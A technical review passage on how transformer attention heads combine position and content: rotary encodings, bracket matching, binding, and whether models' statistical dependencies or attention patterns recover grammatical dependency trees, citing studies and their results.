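The rotary encoding introduced in the first section works on pairs of coordinates. It treats each pair in a query or key as an arrow in a plane, and each pair turns at its own speed as the position increases. The score is the sum of the pairs' dot products:

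$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_c q_{i,c}^{\top}\, R\big((j-i)\,\theta_c\big)\, k_{j,c}, \qquad \theta_c = 10000^{-2(c-1)/d_k}$$

where $R$ is a rotation by the given angle and $c$ numbers the pairs. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Suppose a query and a key of length 1 point in the same direction before rotation. The fastest pair contributes 1 to the score at distance zero, 0.54 one token away and −0.42 two tokens away. The slowest pair still contributes 0.995 at 1,000 tokens away. The fast pairs can therefore pick out an exact position, while the slow pairs compare content almost regardless of distance.

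Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found this division of labour in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Its queries and keys are usually largest in the slow pairs. The exceptions include heads that attend by position alone, such as a previous-token head in the first layer, which relies on the fastest pairs. Such a head can work by having each query equal the key turned by one token's rotation, so that the two line up exactly one token back. A single fast pair would nearly line up again 44 tokens farther back, so the head needs several pairs with different speeds.

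Another head in Gemma uses both position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues found that the head uses the fastest pairs to detect an apostrophe one token back, and they believe a slow pair directs the rest of its attention to the start marker.

Rotary encoding does not by itself make attention favour nearby tokens; any such bias in a trained model is learned. Its inventors argued otherwise, but they assumed that the query and key already point the same way, so that rotation can only move them apart. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is some key whose score with that query is highest at exactly that distance. If queries and keys are random Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance.

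The slow pairs are only approximately independent of position. Over 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair makes about two full turns, which can misalign a query and a key that should match. Llama 3 reduces this problem by slowing the rotation, so the slowest pair turns only about a quarter of a radian over the same length. Barbero and colleagues instead stopped the slowest quarter of the pairs from rotating. In 2-billion-parameter models, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.46 to 4.44. Perplexity was 4.86 without any position encoding.

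### Content can change the preferred distance

In GPT-2's first layer, the score is roughly a position part plus a content part. Rotary encoding mixes the two more thoroughly, as Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, show by describing each arrow by its length and its angle. For a token at distance $D$, the score becomes

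$$s \propto \sum_c |q_c|\,|k_c| \cos\big(D\,\theta_c - (\varphi^k_c - \varphi^q_c)\big)$$

where $\varphi^k_c$ and $\varphi^q_c$ are the angles of the key and the query before rotation. These angles come from content, and they determine the distance at which each pair contributes most.

When a single pair of dimensions rotates by 0.5 radians per token, a token whose key has the same angle as the query gives a cosine of 1 at distance 0 and 0.54 at distance 2. A token whose key angle is 1 radian larger gives a cosine of 0.54 at distance 0 and 1 at distance 2. The interaction measure $\Delta$, applied to the choice of token and the distance, is 1 − 0.54 − 0.54 + 1 = 0.92. It would be zero if the score were the sum of a position part and a content part. Replacing a token can therefore change which distance gets the higher score, not just how high the scores are.

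To remove this effect, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues let content determine only the length of each arrow, while the angle depends on position and a learned constant. They tested the change on a task that requires finding a letter in a string and then moving a given number of places, such as three to the left of "z". Models with rotary encoding got 11% right, compared with 95% for models with the new encoding. The difference was much smaller on ordinary text, where perplexity fell from 15.85 to 15.45 in the largest model, which has 774 million parameters. Apparently, either ordinary text seldom requires this exact combination of "what" and "where", or the models have other ways to handle it.

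Some models separate position from content by rotating only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the score is then the sum of a rotary part and an ordinary dot product, which does not depend directly on distance. One can compute attention from either part alone to see which one gives a particular token a high weight.

Rotary coordinates still carry content, since rotation changes only their angle, and unrotated coordinates can carry position if earlier layers have written it into the residual stream. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, examined a small model that computes the unrotated part of its keys from a compressed version of the residual stream. They tried to identify which of 16 ranges each token's position fell in. In one layer, they were right 21.7% of the time using the compressed vectors and 37.2%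 of the time using the full residual stream. Chance is 6.25%, so the compressed vectors kept some information about position, although S and colleagues call 21.7% barely above chance.

### A head that finds the matching bracket

Brackets are a good test of whether attention follows structure or distance, because the matching bracket may be any number of tokens away. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) studies how Pythia-1B completes artificial strings of nested brackets of four types. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, and one head in the second-to-last layer helps to look up that type.

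Each query and key in this head has 64 rotary coordinates and 192 unrotated ones. Ji and colleagues recomputed the head's attention from each group alone and checked whether the highest attention weight fell on the matching opening bracket. They counted matches at every distance from 2 to 24 tokens equally.

| Coordinates used | Highest weight on the matching bracket |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
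| The 192 unrotated | 15.27% |
| The 64 rotary | 0.041% |

The unrotated coordinates account for most of the head's success. The rotary ones do worse than chance, since picking one of at most 80 visible tokens at random would be right more than 1% of the time. They probably give higher scores to other positions, such as the current token. The complete head puts its highest weight on the correct token in less than a fifth of cases, but it is one of several heads that read the bracket type. Removing the part of its output that points to a particular closing bracket lowers the model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points.

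These percentages don't prove that the head responds to content, because unrotated coordinates can also carry information about position. In a more direct second experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching bracket with the key from the same position in another string, where the opening bracket was of a different type. The average weight on that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063, a drop of 65.5%, so the head passes the replacement test. But a key in such a late layer also contains information about earlier brackets, so the replacement changed some context along with the bracket type.

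Bracket matching also lends itself to the third-token test. Compare these two strings, which differ only in the fourth bracket:

| String so far | Bracket to close next | Its match |
|---|---|---|
| { ( [ | ] | the "[", two places back |
| { ( [ ] ) | } | the "{", four places back |

The "[" and the final ")" are the same in both strings and equally far apart, but "[" matches the final ")" only in the first. A head that always found the match would have to attend differently in the two strings because of the fourth bracket.

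Ji and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their results make it plausible that the head would pass, because earlier layers track which brackets are open. Removing that information from the outputs of eight early components reduced the model's accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Because accuracy depends on many components, this does not show how the head's own attention would change.

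### Finding which features a head matches

A score is a single number, so it doesn't reveal which features of the query and the key produced it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolate one feature at a time. They collect pairs of queries and keys in which the feature matches, and others in which it differs. For each set they average the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, and then they subtract one table from the other:

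$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates. The first is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second records something unrelated. The product of the first coordinates is always 1 in matching pairs and −1 in the others. The remaining products have the same averages in both sets, so they cancel:

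$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & m \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & m \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of this table is the number of dimensions the feature occupies, and a standard matrix decomposition gives the corresponding directions in the queries and keys. In heads trained on artificial data with two known features, the method counted the dimensions correctly as long as the head had enough for both features. Otherwise, the features shared dimensions and the count was wrong.

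Lee and colleagues applied the method to heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that attend to list items in a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, took up a single dimension. When the researchers swapped these coordinates between the keys of two items from different categories, attention shifted from one item to the other, much more than after a swap in random directions. The items stayed in the same positions, so the heads pass the replacement test, and the experiment also identifies the content responsible. Some attention did not move, which suggests that the heads also use other features. Researchers can't use the method to find those unless they already know what to look for.

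### Binding by order and by identity

To answer a question about "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to keep track of who loves what, which researchers call binding. Binding is a natural third-token test because the name in the question determines which token the model should attend to.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models retrieve the answer in three ways, and separated them by transplanting a vector from one text into another. In one of their examples, the main text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The other text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the second text and inserted it at the last token of the first. The model's answer then reveals what the vector contained:

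| What the vector tells the model to find | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair on the list | jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| "Pie" itself | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Questions like "Who loves tea?" require the reflexive one. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, so the model can't find "Tim" by searching for "tea". It has to work out the answer another way and then point to it.

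With 20 groups of words in the text, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from groups close to the right one, so this mechanism located the right group only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. A formula combining all three reproduced the answer probabilities of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using position alone gave 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Mixtures of the three mechanisms also appeared in eight other models with up to 72 billion parameters.

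"Position" here means the order of the groups, not their distance in tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, which changed the distances but not the order. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same even when the text was ten times as long. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the model lost nearly all information about order for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

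Relying on order alone can also make a model fail on longer sequences. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a model trained only on text that solved a binding task by copying position numbers from token to token, without passing on the colours or shapes themselves. It failed when longer sequences contained unfamiliar position numbers.

The transplants show which answers a model retrieves, but not which heads are responsible. Lee and colleagues looked for order and identity directly in attention scores, using texts that place nine objects in nine labelled boxes, followed by a question about where one of the objects is. They chose nine heads in Llama that attend from the last token to the correct box label at least 30% of the time. A head that used only position would do so about 11% of the time if the correct box is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. The last token is always the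 same, so these heads must rely on other tokens, namely the object in the question and the objects next to the labels.

The order feature occupied two or three dimensions of these heads' queries and keys, and the object identity feature occupied nine or ten. Swapping either feature between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Each score is therefore roughly the sum of an order part, an identity part and an unexplained remainder. The softmax combines the two kinds of match in a soft "and", as in an induction head.

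### Changing what the query looks for

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) comes closest to a direct third-token test. In its texts, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what R contains, which is now the sock. If the contents of R and T were swapped instead, the answer would be the toy, even though the objects and the final colon, where the model answers, would be at the same positions in the text.

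Oh and Demberg found that the models do not rewrite the whole list after the swap. They appear to leave the original pairs in place and determine which pair to look up only after the question appears. One hypothesis from earlier research is that the model tags each box and its object with a shared label, called a binding ID. A head at the colon could then find the sock by comparing the label in its query with the labels in the keys.

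To test this, Oh and Demberg averaged the queries from many prompts that required the first pair and from many that required the second, then added the difference between the averages to the query in a new prompt. This changes the label in the query but no earlier token or key. They also changed the labels in the keys of the two pairs, and in a further experiment they changed the query together with the keys of the original pair. If the head compares labels, changing only the query or only the keys should redirect its attention, while the effects of changing both should cancel out. The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the new pair over attention to the original pair.

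| Model | Random change | Query | Keys | Query and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

In Gemma 2 9B, changing the query multiplied the ratio by about 14, and changing both sides undid the effect, as the hypothesis predicts. The model's output also shifted by 4.25 logits toward the object in the other pair. Competition in the softmax can't explain the result, because the measure is a ratio. The scores themselves changed, although the tokens and their distances did not. This is strong evidence that the heads meet the stricter version of the third-token test, although the researchers changed an internal vector rather than a word in the text.

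The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker in the other models. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern, but very weakly. In the two Llama models, only changes to the keys redirected attention. Llama's attention may still use the question, since the larger Llama model answers 99% of these questions correctly and has to find the right object somehow. Oh and Demberg point out that a difference between averages may miss a label that the model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over several parts of the vector. Their prompts were also simple, with one-token objects and usually a single swap, so other mechanisms may matter in ordinary text.

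## Grammatical relations compared with an adjacent-word baseline

The binding experiments used short texts written to have one right answer. Grammatical relations allow a comparable test on ordinary sentences, because linguists have marked them by hand in large collections of text. These relations can link words that are far apart, such as "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", so a model that finds the distant ones must respond to more than how close words are.

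A dependency tree links every word except the root to exactly one other word, its head, so a sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ links. *Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information* (Futrell, Qian and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "The woman saw the green car". Here "woman" and "car" attach to "saw", the first "the" to "woman", and "green" and the second "the" to "car". The attachment score is the share of a sentence's links that a predicted tree also contains, ignoring the direction and type of each link.

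The adjacent-word baseline joins each word to the next. In this sentence it finds three of the five links, a score of 60%, without using any information about the words.

### Do grammatically linked words share more information?

Researchers have long suspected that grammatically linked words also tend to be statistically dependent, although the definition of a grammatical link doesn't require this. Yuret (1998), in *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction*, built a program that started with no grammar, learned from 100 million words of news text, and linked words by their mutual information. Of the links it made between content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs), 60% were correct, and it found half of the correct links between such words. After ten million words of training, it could connect "cause" with "given" across a long sentence.

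Nearness alone could produce such a result, because neighbouring words are more often linked and also tend to share more information. To control for this, Futrell and colleagues used 320 million tokens of English web text to compare linked pairs with unlinked pairs the same distance apart and in the same order. Estimates for individual words were unreliable even with this much text. When they shuffled the pairs, which removes any real relation, the estimate was 0.47 bits instead of zero. They therefore replaced words with their parts of speech, or with one of 300 clusters of similar words. With either replacement, linked pairs shared more information than unlinked pairs at every distance tested, up to seven words in between. A parser had marked the links automatically and probably made more mistakes on long ones, which would tend to shrink the difference.

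There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose we approximate the probability of a sentence by letting each word depend only on its head:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n) \approx \prod_i p(w_i \mid \text{head of } w_i)$$

This approximation is most accurate for the trees with the highest mutual information between words and their heads. Futrell and colleagues propose that linguists implicitly look for such trees. But linked pairs can have higher mutual information on average without being the pairs with the most mutual information in each sentence.

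### Mutual information in context

Ordinary PMI gives two words the same value in every sentence, whereas grammatical links change with the sentence. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, compare "I see that the crows retreated" with "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated". "Crows" is the subject of "retreated" only in the first. They therefore use contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI):

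$$\text{CPMI}(w_i; w_j) = \log_2 \frac{p(w_i \mid \text{all other words})}{p(w_i \mid \text{all other words except } w_j)}$$

A masked model computes the numerator with $w_i$ hidden and the denominator with both words hidden. The average of CPMI over all the word pairs that could fill the two positions is the conditional mutual information between those positions, given the surrounding text.

Take the sentence "That theory is realistic", with made-up probabilities. If only "realistic" is hidden, the model gives it a probability of 0.4%. If "theory" is hidden too, the probability falls to 0.1%. The CPMI is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. Predicting "theory" with and without "realistic" should give the same value, but nothing forces a model's two estimates to agree, so suppose it gives 1.6 bits. Hoover and colleagues add the two, which makes 3.6. Suppose the six pairs come out as follows:

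| Pair | Score | In the annotated tree? |
|---|---|---|
| theory – realistic | 3.6 | Yes |
| That – theory | 3.0 | Yes |
| theory – is | 1.4 | No |
| is – realistic | 0.9 | Yes |
| That – is | 0.3 | No |
| That – realistic | 0.1 | No |

The final step is to find the highest-scoring tree whose links do not cross. Here that tree consists of the top three pairs, two of which are correct. The adjacent-word baseline also has two correct links out of three, but it leaves out the link between "theory" and "realistic", the only correct link that spans another word.

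### A tie that hides a difference

Hoover and colleagues applied this method to 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. As a control, they used word vectors from Word2Vec, an older method whose vectors approximate ordinary PMI and do not take the sentence into account. In the table, precision is the share of predicted links that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated links that the method found. All figures are percentages.

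| Source of the tree | Overall score | Adjacent words: precision, recall | Non-adjacent words: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 22 | 49, 34 | 8, 10 |
| Word vectors | 39 | 61, 59 | 19, 19 |
| XLNet base | 45 | 59, 66 | 29, 25 |
| BERT base | 46 | 57, 72 | 27, 21 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 57, 72 | 32, 24 |
| Joining adjacent words | 49 | 49, 100 | none predicted, 0 |

BERT base has a slightly lower overall score than a rule that links adjacent words regardless of what they are. The rule finds all the links between adjacent words, which make up 49% of the annotated links, and none of the others. BERT base finds 72% of the adjacent links and 21% of the others, which gives an overall score of 46% (0.49 × 0.72 + 0.51 × 0.21 = 0.46).

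Every tree for a sentence has the same number of links, so each distant link that BERT predicts replaces an adjacent one. Linking two adjacent words is correct 49% of the time, while BERT's distant links are correct 27% of the time. Predicting distant links therefore tends to lower the overall score, even though BERT's are more than three times as accurate as those in random trees.

Some of that advantage may still come from distance, since words two apart are linked more often than words ten apart. Random trees with the same link lengths as the annotated trees score 37%, compared with 22% for other random trees. But Word2Vec, which has no information about word order, still gets 19% of its distant links right. Word meanings evidently help, and context helps further.

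Hoover and colleagues also tested whether better methods would find more of the grammar:

- Word choice carries a lot of information that has nothing to do with grammar, so they repeated the calculation with parts of speech in place of words. The best result was 48%, with BERT base, and XLNet's scores fell.
- They compared two versions of a left-to-right recurrent network, one trained only on text and one also trained to reconstruct grammatical trees. The scores were 44% and 45%.
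- They used a multilingual BERT on 1,000 sentences in each of 20 languages. It beat the adjacent-word baseline in German (46% to 42%) but lost clearly in Korean (49% to 58%) and Arabic (45% to 58%).

The models recovered some relations better than others. XLNet recovered 47% of the links between verbs and their direct objects, compared with 21% for a baseline that links adjacent words. But among non-adjacent words, no model recovered more than half of the links of any type.

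### Averaging over the words that could have appeared

CPMI is calculated only for the words actually in the sentence, so it can understate how closely two positions depend on each other. In "She ate something", "something" is little help in predicting the verb, but "pizza" would help a lot. In *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) instead estimated the conditional mutual information, which averages CPMI over the words that could fill both positions. They did this by hiding two words and sampling many replacements for both from BERT.

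Their reason for expecting masked training to reveal grammar is close to the argument about pseudo-likelihood and couplings, but they also allow for a shared topic. Zhang and Hashimoto prove that if $Z$ is the topic, then

$$I(x_i; x_j \mid \text{rest}) - I(x_i; x_j \mid Z, \text{rest}) \;\le\; 2H(Z \mid \text{rest})$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the topic, in bits. If the other words make football 99% likely, $H$ is 0.08 bits, so the topic can add at most 0.16 bits to the measured dependence between "goal" and "referee". If they leave it at 50%, the limit is 2 bits, which rules out very little.

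A second result bounds the error of the estimate by how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities. A model with a low enough loss must therefore estimate conditional mutual information well. For weakly dependent tokens, the bound guarantees little, because the error may be larger than the dependence.

The table shows attachment scores on 389 sentences of up to ten words and on 200 longer ones, again in percent.

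| Source of the tree | Short sentences | Longer sentences (24 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 28.5 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary PMI | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| Conditional PMI of the actual words | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Joining adjacent words | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| Conditional mutual information | 58.7 | 50.6 |

With the actual words, BERT falls just short of the adjacent-word baseline, as it did for Hoover and colleagues. Averaging puts it ahead by 4.6 points on short sentences and 2.9 on longer ones. The gains are largest where grammar links distant words. Conditional mutual information recovers 59% of the links between verbs and direct objects, compared with 30% for the baseline, and 43% of the links between the two halves of phrases like "A and B", compared with 8%. It does much worse on the parts of numbers such as "five million", recovering 51% of the links compared with the baseline's 93%.

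The two teams interpret similar numbers differently. Zhang and Hashimoto see a close correspondence between statistical and grammatical dependence. Hoover and colleagues, who knew of this work, were less optimistic about recovering grammar from a model's probabilities. A lead of three to five points over a baseline that ignores the words modestly supports Zhang and Hashimoto's view, but the results for particular relations show that the lead doesn't come from words being close together.

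### What single attention heads do

These experiments measured predictions, which depend on the whole model. Earlier work looked for grammar in the attention weights themselves. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each of BERT's 144 heads by linking each word to the other word it attended to most. For each grammatical relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed offset, such as always choosing the word two places to the left.

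| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the car") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("stock market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Choosing the best of 144 heads favours the heads somewhat, but it can't explain a 47-point gap for direct objects. A purely positional kernel would do no better than a fixed offset, so the direct-object head must respond to content. No single head came close to covering grammar as a whole. Another head linked pronouns to an earlier mention of the same thing (such as "it" to "chicken") 64% of the time, compared with 29% for choosing the nearest mention.

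Since different attention heads handle different relations, Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier to combine them, using word vectors to decide how much weight to give each attention head for each pair of words. The classifier found the correct syntactic head for 77% of words. This shows how much grammatical information the attention weights contain together, but the classifier learned from annotated trees, so BERT itself may not combine the weights in this way.

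In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) studied GPT-2 Small, a left-to-right model, and measured the share of each head's attention that fell on grammatically linked words. The share was highest in the middle layers. But the head with the highest share, 42%, attended to the previous token, and its pattern hardly changed from one text to another. It scored well because 42% of neighbouring tokens in their texts were linked, so a high share can reflect nearness alone.

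### Tests on later models

Most research of this kind is about old models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on grammar in transformers and found that 58% of the results concerned BERT or its variants. Only 19% of the studies changed something inside the model to see whether its behaviour changed too. Without such an intervention, researchers can't tell whether a head that attends from verbs to their objects contributes to the model's predictions.

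Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, repeated the classifier test on InternLM2-1.8B, a left-to-right model. After training on only 200 short texts, the classifier located the grammatical head of 52% of tokens. The researchers also examined the OV circuits and found that certain attention heads, when attending to a verb, raised the logit of its subject or object more than the logits of most other words in the text. An attention head's output can therefore reflect a grammatical relation even where its attention pattern does not connect the two words.

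Timkey and Linzen (2026, *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*) intervened on four heads in GPT-2 Small that usually attend from verbs to their subjects. Their sentences had a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The woman by the window is", where "amused" fits the woman and "dusty" fits the window. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "window". They measured the model's preference on a scale where 1 means it predicts as if the text were "The woman is" and 0 means it predicts as if the text were "The window is".

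The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. It was also unclear whether the four heads had a special role. In a comparison that used only word pairs like "amused" and "dusty", redirecting four random heads had a larger effect than redirecting these four in 12% of simulations, too many to rule out chance. In another, which used the probabilities of all next words, the figure was 3.5%, just low enough to count as significant.

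Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the model also carry information about the subject. The intervention may not have removed that information from these four heads either. "Woman" comes before "window", so earlier layers could already have copied information about the woman to the position of "window". The experiment covered 48 sentences of one type in a model from 2019, and newer models may differ.

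*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports stronger effects of single heads in newer models that translate between languages. Copying one head's output from one text to another changed the grammar of the translation. The most influential heads had three to five times the effect of an average head in the same layer in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, but less than twice the effect in mGPT. These heads affect which construction the model produces, but this does not show that they track the subject of a given verb.

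Feed-forward layers also respond to grammatical relations. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the units that respond most to particular grammatical rules. For agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, most of these units were in feed-forward layers. For several other rules, including those that determine what a pronoun can refer to, most were in attention layers. When the agreeing words are separated, attention must still carry information from one to the other before a feed-forward layer can use both.

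### Does a mismatch with the tree mean that a dependence is missing?

Hoover and colleagues conclude that statistical dependence, as these models estimate it, is a poor predictor of grammatical links. Their results also give some reason to think that the models fail to represent conditional dependence. If grammatically linked words share more information than others, a model that misses half the links may be missing real dependences. The models also share only 25% to 48% of their links with each other. Since they all estimate the same quantities for the same sentences, they can't all be right, although small errors in the scores can change a tree.

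But the inference requires the strongest conditional dependences in a sentence to form the annotated tree, and often they do not. In one of Zhang and Hashimoto's examples, the annotated tree attaches "or" to the noun before it, while BERT's estimates link "or" to an earlier "either". This dependence is real, because "either" makes "or" far more likely, but it counts as an error in the scoring.

A grammatical link can also carry almost no conditional information. In "Both keys to the cabinet are on the table", "both" already shows that the subject is plural. Hiding "keys" should therefore barely change the probability of "are", although "keys" is still the subject's main noun. A weak measured dependence is correct here, and the resulting tree may leave the link out.

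A tree can also have too few links to represent every dependence. In the artificial sequences of sums modulo 3, nine tokens had 12 linked pairs, but a tree over nine tokens has only eight links. Even a tree built from a perfect model of the dependences would miss at least four of them. For real sentences, the score also depends on the annotators' conventions. Some conventions link "theory" with "is" and "is" with "realistic". Joining neighbours in "That theory is realistic" would then score 100% instead of 67%, with no change in the language or the model.

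BERT's training history suggests the same conclusion. Hoover and colleagues trained a BERT model from scratch and found that its attachment score peaked after about 100,000 steps, while its predictions kept improving until about a million. Zhang and Hashimoto's bound implies that better predictions should eventually bring better estimates of conditional dependence. If so, those estimates were improving without moving closer to the annotated trees. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single training run and uses CPMI for the actual words.

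A model can contain a complete tree even when the attachment score is low. *Derivational Probing* (2025) cites work by Hewitt and Manning, who found a linear transformation of BERT's internal vectors in which the distance between two words reflects the number of links between them in the tree. They learned the transformation from annotated trees, so it shows that the information is present, but not that BERT uses it.

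A more direct test for a particular dependence is to compare a model's predictions for sentences that differ in one word. A standard English benchmark tests, for example, whether a model gives "Many girls insulted themselves" a higher probability than "Many girls insulted herself". In the results that Graichen and colleagues collected, the median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement, but below 75% for several rules that involve meaning as well as form, such as where words like "ever" can appear.
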